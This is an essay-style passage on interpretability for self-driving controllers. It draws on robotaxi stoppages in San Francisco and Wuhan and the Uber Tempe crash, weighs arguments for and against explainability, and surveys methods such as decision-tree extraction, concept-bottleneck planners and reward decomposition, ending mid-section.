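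On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed and some waited in the road for an answer.

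The cars affected one another through their shared queue for remote help. In an invented example, staff can answer ten requests a minute. Waits stay short if nine come in each minute, but if twelve come in, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 12 minutes. Asking for help is a cautious choice for a single car, and "waiting for confirmation" would be a true explanation for every car in the queue, but the gridlock came from many cars making that choice at once.

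Waymo robotaxis that stalled during a December power outage in San Francisco held up emergency crews. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, and that a video at a hearing in March showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo apologised and said it was giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively.

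The public explanation took months and still has gaps. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January Waymo acknowledged to California's regulator a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders, but did not disclose how many cars had stalled or give a timeline. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had written earlier in 2025 that he did not know what a Waymo does while it waits for remote help. He repeats the remark in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* because the answer matters for safety. The car might keep moving safely, or it might pause in the road.

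Dozens of Waymos became stranded in San Francisco traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November the company paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

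The largest known stoppage that the operator has not publicly explained happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, and that police blamed a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt, but passengers were stranded for hours and videos showed that other vehicles had run into some of the cars.

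An unofficial account, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety response that stopped each car where it was. Baidu has not publicly confirmed this account. If it is correct, every car behaved as its designers intended, but a response that might have protected one car on a quiet street blocked main roads when a hundred cars stopped at once. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Apollo Go resumed limited service in outlying parts of Wuhan in August but by early September had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

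## The safety arguments for requiring interpretability, and the objections

After a stoppage like the one in Wuhan, several groups want an explanation for different purposes. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists eight groups: people affected by a system's output, ordinary users, expert users, regulators, service providers, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. It also lists six purposes: to make the system clearer, to show that it complies with the law, to give confidence in a particular output, to help people understand enough to consent or take control, to provide grounds for a challenge, and to help improve the system. A regulator needs an explanation before approving a system, a user while it is running, and an investigator after something has gone wrong.

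Some of these purposes have little to do with safety. Someone who challenges a refused loan, for example, usually wants fairness. But five arguments link interpretability to safety, and critics have disputed premises in all of them.

### Finding defects before deployment

1. A learned controller can pass its tests and still have a dangerous defect.
2. By examining how the controller reaches its decisions, developers can find some defects that the tests missed.
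3. Developers should use every practicable means of finding dangerous defects before they put a controller on the road.

Therefore, developers should be able to examine how the controller reaches its decisions.

McDermid and colleagues offer evidence from intensive care for the second premise, that examination finds what tests miss. They compared two neural networks that predict whether a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The networks were 86.5 and 87.1 per cent accurate, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either. The researchers then used DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity with its activity on a neutral reference input and scores each input variable by its contribution to the difference. In the slightly more accurate network, the patient's age and gender affected the prediction. In the other, their scores were near zero, and measurements that clinicians normally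 consider, such as depth of breathing, counted for more. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the less accurate network is less biased, but a regulator could use the result to decide what to ask about.

Some philosophers think performance evidence is enough. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) recounts Alex John London's argument that accuracy should come before explanation in areas of medicine where nobody understands the underlying causes well. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. London argues that a rule favouring explainable systems over accurate ones would leave some patients undiagnosed.

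Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, and that there may be a more direct way to get it. To find out whether a system discriminates, for instance, they can compare its results for different groups. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detects 93 per cent of cases, against 73 per cent for human operators, and does so 30 seconds sooner on average. Robbins would judge it on accuracy alone. But the operator can still catch a case that the software misses, whereas a car's controller acts on its own mistakes.

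Following Krishnan's advice, developers who suspect that car A yields to car B's shadow instead of to car B would test it on overcast days. But somebody has to suspect the shadow first, and an explanation can prompt that suspicion. This is a good reason to use explanations to devise tests, but a much weaker reason to reject an opaque controller that has done well in thorough testing. Buijsman, who defends explainability, concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results overall, an argument based on results gives no reason to reject it.

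### Predicting behaviour in conditions nobody has tested

1. On public roads, a controller will meet conditions in which nobody has tested it.
2. Test results alone do not show what it will do there.
3. People who understand how it reaches its decisions can predict what it will do there.
4. Nobody should put a controller into service unless somebody can predict its behaviour in the conditions it is likely to meet.

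Therefore, somebody must understand how the controller reaches its decisions.

London's comparison with medicine is weakest at the second premise. A headache tablet works just as well after a rival firm changes its own tablet, but a car's crash record may stop being a good guide to its safety as soon as another company updates its cars.

The third premise, that understanding allows prediction, holds reasonably well for a controller simple enough to read. Someone who reads that one fleet's rule is "give way to the right" can foresee trouble when it meets a fleet whose rule is that the first to arrive goes first. The evidence that explanations of opaque models help people predict behavior is poor. Buijsman reviews experiments in which people saw either a score for the importance of each input or examples of how different inputs would have changed the output. They became no better at predicting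 what the system would do with new inputs. Buijsman concludes that these methods failed to produce understanding. If so, the experiments don't show whether real understanding would improve prediction.

Human drivers seem to be an exception to the fourth premise, since examiners license them without inspecting their brains. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. People can give reasons for their decisions, but these are often rationalisations that leave out the mental processes responsible. For example, a loan officer may cite an applicant's finances when the decision was really based on the applicant's smart appearance in the first few seconds.

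In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but replies that their opacity is "stable and uniform". Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, while AI systems change fast and differ in their data and goals. This would explain why a driving examiner can learn enough about a candidate in under an hour. The candidate probably shares the examiner's basic perception and fear of crashing, whereas a network might not. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway, an error no examiner would think to test a person for.

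Hill's reply seems right about strange errors, but uniformity isn't always an advantage. Cars that run the same network are more alike than any group of people, so one fault can stop a hundred of them at once.

### Letting a supervisor intervene in time

1. A controller will sometimes choose a dangerous action.
2. A human supervisor who recognises the mistake in time can prevent the harm.
3. An explanation given while the controller is acting helps the supervisor to recognise the mistake.

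Therefore, a supervised controller should come with explanations of its decisions as it makes them.

A driver in a moving car seldom has enough time to read an explanation and act on it. At 50 kilometres per hour, a driver who spends two seconds reading "no car approaching from the right" travels nearly 28 metres before starting to react. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations during a drive would be useful to drivers. The argument for such explanations applies better to slower decisions, such as those Waymo's remote staff make when a car requests confirmation at a dark traffic light.

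Even with plenty of time, people often supervise badly. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those who also saw the answers of an 86 per cent accurate AI system were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, because they usually stuck to their own view when the system disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, and put in less effort. Neither task resembles driving, but both show that pairing a good system with a human supervisor does not guarantee good decisions.

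Critics of the third premise, that explanations help supervisors spot mistakes, object that an explanation can create false confidence. McDermid and colleagues warn that people will place unjustified trust in a system if its explanations look more rigorous and complete than they are. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, note that critics regard algorithm-generated explanations as rationalisations after the fact. Even a faithful explanation can mislead. If car A's sensors have missed car B, the message "no car approaching from the right" correctly gives the controller's reason for going, but it reassures the supervisor when they should intervene.

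On the other side, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Buijsman also cites an experiment with reasoning puzzles, in which participants who saw only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after it began to make more mistakes. In a few other studies, explanations reduced over-reliance when researchers designed them to make the system's answer easier to check. An explanation on car A's screen might therefore help more if it showed where the sensors had a clear view, so that the supervisor could look at the rest of the road.

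### Investigating accidents and assigning responsibility

1. After a serious crash, investigators need to find the cause, and courts need to decide who is liable.
2. The cause may lie in a controller's decision.
3. Investigators cannot find the cause of the crash without an explanation of that decision.

Therefore, investigators must be able to explain a controller's past decisions.

Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) makes a similar case on behalf of courts and insurers, and notes that even manufacturers often don't understand their cars' decisions. But the inquiry into the first pedestrian death involving an automated test car suggests that the third premise is too strong.

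On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Data from the car allowed investigators to reconstruct the final seconds:

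| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Returned to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second hold on braking |
| 0.2 | Ended the hold, sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |

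The car was travelling at about 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg. The system's design accounted for much of this sequence. It made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software also stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second braking hold to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. A rough calculation, assuming deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, suggests that full braking from the start of the hold would have cut the impact speed to under 20 miles per hour.

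A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down repeatedly, and phone records showed that a television programme was streaming. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

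The sequence of classifications does not show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. An explanation of the model could have addressed that. For example, engineers could have replayed the sensor data with the bicycle removed and checked whether the software then recognised a pedestrian. The answer would have helped Uber repair the classifier, but it would probably have made little difference to who was responsible, because engineers should expect a classifier to switch between classifications, and Uber's design choices made the system lose time when this happened.

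But the data were informative partly because the software worked in stages that people could understand. If a single network had turned sensor readings directly into steering and braking, it might have produced no "vehicle" or "bicycle" labels to record. Investigators would then have needed an explanation of the model just to learn how it had interpreted the scene.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of explanation investigators need. Zerilli and colleagues prefer explanations that treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, over explanations of its internal workings. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, object with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018 and killed 189 people. Saying that the plane's stabilising software "believed" the nose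 was too high and "decided" to push it down would leave out the fault engineers had to fix. The design relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. The objection is sound, but engineers had written that software's rules, so the crash is better evidence for keeping and examining design documents than for making learned models interpretable.

Courts also need to know what people did. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods describe how a model produced an output but do not justify the output. Justifying it requires examining the choices people made during development, such as whether the training data covered every type of junction in the country where the car would drive.

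### Making up for a missing specification

1. Engineers normally check a safety-critical component against a specification of what it should do.
2. Nobody can write a complete specification for driving among other people.
3. People who can see a controller's reasons can recognise bad ones, including some that they would not have thought to prohibit.

Therefore, people need to see the controller's reasons to make up for what the specification leaves out.

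*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gave an influential version of this argument, tracing the need for interpretability to goals that people cannot fully formalise. The second premise is hard to dispute. Uber's omission of pedestrians away from crosswalks and the missing reward for giving way in Tartu were both gaps of this kind. A reviewer of hand-written software may notice that no instruction covers a case. As Delseny and colleagues observe, data rather than instructions essentially determine how a learned component behaves, so a reviewer may have no instructions to check for such a gap.

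Robbins objects to the third premise with what he calls a catch-22. To judge whether a controller's reasons are acceptable, people must already know which reasons are acceptable. But if they know that, they can write those reasons as ordinary rules and do without machine learning. Suppose a bank's system rejects an applicant for being short. An employee must know which factors should count, such as income and debt, to see that this is a bad reason, and the bank could put those factors directly into a formula.

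This works well for loans, which may depend on a few figures that people can list. It works less well for driving, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than writing down all the good ones. A driving instructor knows that car A should not yield to a shadow, but could not write a program that finds car B in a rainy camera image. The catch-22 applies more strongly to the part of the controller that decides who goes first once it knows where the cars are. If people can say exactly what would make that decision acceptable, a written rule may well be the better choice.

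Robbins also argues that particular decisions, rather than AI systems as such, need explanations, depending on the harm they could do. A car makes thousands of small steering corrections that need no explanation. But it is hard to say in advance which corrections will need one, since an ordinary correction can turn out to have caused a crash.

### Should high-stakes models be interpretable from the start?

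Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* weighs three responses to opacity: explaining the model after training, relying on its proven reliability, and making it interpretable by design. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known advocate of interpretable design, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the opaque model. Rudin therefore recommends using models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions.

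Using an interpretable model at least partly answers the worry about false confidence, because its explanation cannot differ from what the model computes. The main dispute is whether interpretable models perform worse. McDermid and colleagues consider them less powerful than many alternatives. For automated vehicles, they think it may be justifiable to use a more powerful model and explain its decisions after incidents. Rudin denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities and not raw pixels. Buijsman cites comparisons in which more explainable models showed no clear tendency to be less accurate. *How transparency changed over time* likewise gives a 2018 competition to predict credit risk as an example of a problem that a simple algorithm can solve as well as a complicated one.

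Matching a neural network's performance with a readable model would be much harder for camera-based driving than for credit risk, because cameras produce millions of pixel values with no individual meaning. The Tartu policy is a more promising candidate, since its inputs are already positions and speeds. Its developers could train an interpretable controller on the same inputs and compare it with the existing policy.

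The safety case for an interpretable controller depends heavily on the size of any performance gap. Suppose an opaque controller has five crashes per million miles and an interpretable one has six. Over 200 million miles, the interpretable controller would have 200 more crashes. To justify its use on safety grounds, interpretability would have to help people prevent at least that many, for instance by making faults easier to find and fix. If the two controllers crashed equally often, even a small safety benefit from interpretability would be enough.

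In a review of the debate in medicine, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all opaque tools. A self-driving car acts autonomously, so this conclusion seems to count against an opaque controller. Delseny and colleagues put more weight on strong guarantees about the controller's behaviour. The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can provide such guarantees when the car shares the road with other companies' cars.

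### What each argument requires

Different projects need interpretability for different reasons, as Ward notes in *Interpretability requirements*, and the five arguments likewise call for different things.

The arguments from untested conditions and missing specifications call for an interpretable model, because people have to judge decisions the controller has not made yet, and an explanation of a past decision, such as why a car braked, may not apply to them. The requirement need not cover the whole system. A car could use an opaque network to locate other vehicles and a readable rule to decide which one goes first, though its behaviour would then be only as predictable as the network's output.

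Explanations of single decisions can be enough for finding defects and for supervision. Developers can collect thousands of them and turn the suspicious ones into tests, so an occasional false explanation leads only to a wasted test. But a supervisor who has to act immediately needs an explanation that is correct and quick to check.

Accident investigation depends mainly on good records of the sensor data, the software's intermediate results, the exact version of the network and the developers' decisions. Investigators who have the inputs and the network can work out an explanation months later, but without the inputs they may be unable to reconstruct the decision, even if they can read every rule in the controller.

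## Making a single controller understandable

Engineers can give a controller a form that people can read, leave it opaque and explain it separately, or partly combine the two. Saulières's survey covers more than 250 papers on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Of these, 34 describe methods that first train an opaque controller and then fit a readable model to it. Half of the 34 use a decision tree as the readable model.

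### Decision trees copied from a network

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests that leads to an action. Car A's tree might test whether a car is approaching from the right, then whether that car is less than three seconds away, and end in "yield" if both are true. Each test and each final action is a node, and the final actions are called leaves.

Trees are hard to train by trial and error. Reinforcement learning improves a network through many tiny adjustments to its parameters, and a tree offers few adjustments of that kind, since a test is either in it or not. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, got round this by training a network first and a tree second. Their algorithm, VIPER, has four steps:

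1. Let the trained network drive, and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a sample from the recordings, favouring states where a wrong action is costly, and fit a tree to it.
3. Let the tree drive. Record the states it reaches, each with the action the network would have taken there.
4. Add these to the earlier recordings and go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

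Step 3 comes from an older algorithm, DAgger, and supplies the recovery examples that ordinary imitation lacks. A half-trained tree makes mistakes that lead it into unfamiliar situations, and the network then gives the right action for each one.

The weighting in step 2 is VIPER's own contribution. The chance of drawing a recorded state is proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the value of carrying on as the network would, minus the value of the worst available action. Take the Tartu rewards again and suppose that car B is certain to go. Yielding is worth 0.20 to car A and going is worth −1.5, so the weight is 1.70. On an empty road, going is worth 0.25 and a pointless wait 0.20, so the weight is 0.05. VIPER would draw the first state 34 times as often as the second, which pushes the tree to get that one right.

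Counting how often a tree agrees with the network can be badly misleading. In a small artificial problem from Bastani and colleagues, a policy that copies the best policy in every state but one earns nothing, while another that differs from the best policy almost everywhere earns nearly the maximum. A tree that matches car A's network 99 per cent of the time could still be wrong in the states where cars crash.

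The tests of VIPER used simple problems. In the video game Pong, it produced a tree of 769 nodes that won every point, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. The tree's inputs were a handful of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, rather than the screen image. Balancing a pole on a cart took a tree of three nodes. Controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757, and the tree scored 4,014 to the network's 4,189.

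Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can check them quickly. In a simplified version of Pong, a checking program took less than five seconds to find a case in which a 31-node tree missed the ball because the paddle oscillated near the edge of the screen. The researchers found the part of the tree responsible and added one test at the top that led to a safer action. The program then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, but the researchers could not tell whether it made others.

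*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that other trees can balance size and performance better than VIPER's. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the Pong comparison and found that trees of equal size performed about equally well with and without the weights, so the tenfold saving may not hold generally. Other researchers have extended VIPER to grow trees jointly for several agents.

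It is also unclear how readable a tree of 769 nodes is. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes working out a single action from reading the whole policy. If the Pong tree is balanced, a person needs about nine tests to work out an action but must read all 384 to know everything the tree might do. Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 small policies to trained networks, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks, and used running time and file size as stand-ins for the two kinds of effort. No type of policy was best on every task. A tree gave the best balance of reward and readability on Pong, and a small network did so on a moon-landing task.

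The number of inputs mattered a great deal. None of their policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game whose state is a list of 180 numbers. The Tartu policy receives nearly 600, if each position takes two numbers and each speed one. A readable tree for the whole policy therefore seems unlikely any time soon, even though its inputs are meaningful quantities. A tree that only determines which car goes first, using a few numbers about each car, is more realistic.

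Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, give recent figures for trees with at most 1,024 leaves:

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot (Swimmer) | 355 | 355 |
| Moon landing (LunarLander) | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

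The tree can outperform the network, perhaps because a simpler policy generalises better, but on the two hardest tasks it loses around half the reward.

Ringer and Tokic then shrink the trees. Their method removes the nodes that the controller visits least often, runs the smaller tree, and restores the nodes if the reward has fallen too far. On a second version of the moon landing, a tree with 32 leaves scored 206, compared with 237 for the original with 1,024, though scores varied widely between runs. This procedure is risky for a car because the tests that matter most in an emergency may be the ones its controller visits least. If no emergency happens during the trial runs, removing those tests does not lower the reward.

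A decision tree that controls a car shows what the car will do and under what conditions. If the neural network it was derived from stays in control, the tree is only a surrogate that approximates the network's behavior. To derive the tree, developers need the network, a simulator, and inputs that are each meaningful on their own. The tree doesn't include the reasons for its tests, so a reader can see that car A yields to a car less than three seconds away, but not why the limit is three seconds instead of two.

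### Policies written as programs

A program can do arithmetic that a decision tree has to approximate with many separate tests. For example, one line of code can make the car brake in proportion to its closing speed. *SPOT* (2025) traces the idea of writing policies as programs to a 2018 method that used a small, purpose-built programming language. Bastani and colleagues noted at the time that neural networks outperformed such programs even at balancing a pole.

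Language models have made programs much easier to produce. *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to write rules for driving on a simulated motorway. The model first writes its tactics in ordinary language, such as when to change lanes. It then turns them into a Python function, structured as a decision tree, that drives the car. After a crash, the model uses a record of the vehicles' movements to determine whether the tactics or the code were at fault, and revises whichever was.

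In the densest traffic, the resulting rules drove safely for 13.55 seconds on average, compared with 10.10 seconds for a system that consulted a language model at every decision and 5.50 seconds for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The rules took less than a millionth of a second to choose an action, while the language-model system took more than 12 seconds. The comparison with the network is weak because the network trained for only 90,000 steps at one decision a second, or 25 hours of driving, while the Tartu policy had the equivalent of 57 years.

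The rules also became harder to read as the task became harder. In lighter traffic, Zeng and colleagues asked for an aggressive driving style and raised vehicle density from 0.75 to 1.25 on the simulator's scale. The number of nodes rose only from 49 to 65, but the longest chain of tests grew from 10 to 34.

*COvolve* (2026) has a language model improve a driving program for CARLA, the simulator in which the Tartu team tested its policy. Each revision may contain exactly one structural change, which should make the program's history easy to review. The instructions also require the car to brake to a stop if its input is invalid. By one unofficial account, a similar response blocked roads in Wuhan. Because the controller is a program, a reviewer can find the line that stops the car and question it.

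Performance is still a problem for some programs. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports that control programs evolved with a language model earned a lower average reward than neural networks. However, the best program for a car-racing game in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) completed the track smoothly by adjusting its steering and throttle to the car's speed.

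As with a decision tree, a reader can work out what a program will do in any situation by tracing through it, though this can take patience. The developers need a simulator and a separate system that identifies objects in camera images. Variable names in generated code can also be misleading. A variable called "safe_distance" may hold a distance that is not safe, so the reader has to check how it is calculated.

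### Networks that pass through named concepts

Developers can also keep a neural network but require its decisions to pass through a few named quantities. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) describes CW-Net, a system of this kind built at MIT and the self-driving company Motional. *Nature* published the work on 2 September 2026, according to *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026), but the figures that follow are from the 2024 preprint.

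Motional's original planner considers 146 possible paths for the car. It turns each path, together with the scene, into a list of numbers that have no individual meaning. A final layer scores how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car takes the path with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues replaced this final layer with two others. The first estimates whether certain concepts apply, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second scores the path from those estimates alone. The researchers trained the new layers on labelled scenes and on the original planner's choices, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

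The score depends only on the concept estimates, so the estimates on the driver's screen are part of what caused the decision. In simulation, the modified planner's driving performance differed from the original's by less than 1 per cent.

On a closed course, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the estimate for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before each stop, although there was no such vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place and the estimate peaked again. In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, yet the estimate for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver grew wary and began the tests at lower speeds. The team later found that the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit this one. A separate set of hand-written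 rules had stopped the car each time, so the car's behaviour alone would not have revealed the defect.

A third case is weaker evidence for the design because the team tested a variant in which the original planner drove and the concept estimates ran alongside it without influencing the car. The car stopped near parked vehicles, and the concept "close to another vehicle" correctly pointed to them as the cause.

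The concept estimates were also poor. When the system reported that a concept applied, it was right only 23 per cent of the time, averaged across concepts. Surprisingly, a planner restricted to these estimates drove as well as the original, possibly because training pushed the concept layer to reproduce the planner's choices as well as the labels. The layer's outputs may therefore carry useful information that the concept names do not describe. If so, a passenger who reads "close to another vehicle" would be seeing a real cause of the decision under a misleading name.

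The method shows which familiar type of situation a decision depended on. It requires access to the network's internal layers, the original training data and a label for every concept. It does not show how the network recognised the situation, so the team could tell that the car had reacted to a stopped vehicle that did not exist, but not what had caused the planner to infer one.

### Explaining a controller that stays opaque

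If the network has to stay as it is, the available explanations depend on what else the developers have kept:

| Method | Question about car A | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which parts of the scene affected this choice? | The network, and inputs that researchers can alter |
| Reward decomposition | What did it expect from each possible action? | A reward made of separate terms, and a value estimate for each |
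| Behaviour summary | What does it do when the choice matters most? | A simulator and the network's value estimates |
| Logged experiences | Which events in training led to this choice? | A complete record of the training |

A **saliency map** marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. One way to make one is to hide each object in turn and run the network again. Suppose car A's network gives "brake" a probability of 0.90. Hiding car B lowers the probability to 0.15, while hiding a parked van lowers it only to 0.88. The map would show car B brightly and the van hardly at all. Other methods calculate the influence from the network's parameters, as DeepLIFT did for the patients on ventilators.

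The map does not show why car B mattered, which could be because of its speed, its position or its shadow. It can also miss a cause. If two cars approach from the right and either is reason enough to brake, hiding only one barely changes the probability of braking. The map would then show neither car as important.

**Reward decomposition** uses the fact that a reward is often a sum of separate terms. If R is the sum of terms R_c, then the expected return for the same policy splits in the same way:

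Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where *c* runs over the terms. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, apply this to a simulated motorway driver with separate rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. The network has shared lower layers and one output for each kind of reward. Adding the outputs gives the usual Q, so the parts are the same numbers that the controller uses to choose.

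With invented figures for car A, the comparison between braking and continuing might look like this:

| | Safety | Progress | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Continue | −1.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Advantage of braking | +1.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Car A brakes because the gain in safety outweighs the losses in progress and comfort. If hard braking lowered the comfort score by 0.7 instead of 0.3, the total for braking would fall to 0.1 and the car would continue. Developers could see from the separate scores, but not from the totals, that the car was taking a risk at a junction to spare its passengers a jolt.

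The parts are predictions and may be wrong. If the network has not detected car B, the safety figure for "continue" will look excellent. The method can also show only the terms that the designers wrote into the reward. The Tartu reward has no term for giving way, so no column could show that the car had failed to do so. The method cannot be used on a controller trained purely by imitation, because there is no reward to divide.

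A **behaviour summary** is a short selection of clips from many hours of driving. The aim is to choose moments that tell a viewer the most about the policy. A simple measure of a moment's importance is the gap in value between the best and the worst action, which is also the weight in VIPER. Amitai and colleagues use a measure based on what happens next. At each state in a simulation, they let the controller take its preferred action and continue for a few steps. They then return to the same state, force it to take its second choice, and let it continue again. The importance of the state is

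|V(s_p) − V(s_q)|

where s_p is the situation at the end of the first run and s_q the situation at the end of the second. Viewers see both runs in the same clip, with a red rectangle for the car that took the other action. In the study, the method ran 200 simulations, followed each alternative for seven steps and kept the four most important clips. Participants judged a driver's preferences better when they saw these clips together with the decomposed rewards than when they saw either alone.

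Four clips show little of ordinary driving, and they show what the controller does but not why. More seriously, importance depends on the controller's own estimates of value. Motional's planner apparently took no account of the cyclist. A network like that might assign nearly the same value to stopping and to driving on into the cyclist's path, and the summary would then leave out the moment viewers most needed to see. In traffic, the second run also depends on how the simulator makes the other cars respond.

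Explanation by **logged experiences** traces a choice back to events in training. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does this for a driving controller without a neural network. The controller reduces each scene to seven coarse features, such as speed and the gap to the nearest object, and looks up the best of nine actions in a table of Q values. The researchers trained it in CARLA, finishing on a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. They logged every change to the table and marked as "bad experiences" those that involved a collision, leaving the road, failing to yield to a pedestrian or a similar event.

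Since each change is simple arithmetic, the researchers can replay the log exactly with parts of it altered. With the full log, the controller reached its goal from 33 of 40 test positions. It never reached the goal when they left out the bad experiences from the last stage of training, or when they kept those experiences but deleted the penalties.

To explain a single choice, the researchers look for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the choice if altered. In one case, the controller braked and steered left when it could have accelerated straight ahead. The cause was episode 435 of its training, in which it had gone straight in the same state and left the road. Braking left was ahead of going straight by 6.14 with that episode in the log, but behind by 1.49 without it. When the researchers kept the event and deleted only its penalty, braking left was still ahead by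 0.48. So the penalty made most of the difference, but the controller had also learned from the drive ending there.

Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions in this way, and for 25 of them a single bad experience was enough. These results are less decisive than they seem. Many of the controller's choices on the full loop were nearly ties, so a small change could easily reverse them. Bad experiences made up 22 per cent of the log for the last stage, and the team did not test the effect of deleting an equal number of ordinary ones. In four of the six training stages, removing the bad experiences changed the outcome for at most two of the 40 test positions.

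The explanation is also limited to logged events, so it can show which event led the controller to avoid an action, but not whether avoiding it is a good choice. Exact replay does not carry over easily to a neural network, because every update changes parameters that affect its behavior in many situations. Repeating the Tartu training without one crash would take another 8 to 10 days, and the altered policy would encounter different situations during training.

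### Driving models that write their reasons

Some recent driving models produce a sentence of explanation along with a path. The best documented is NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it works:

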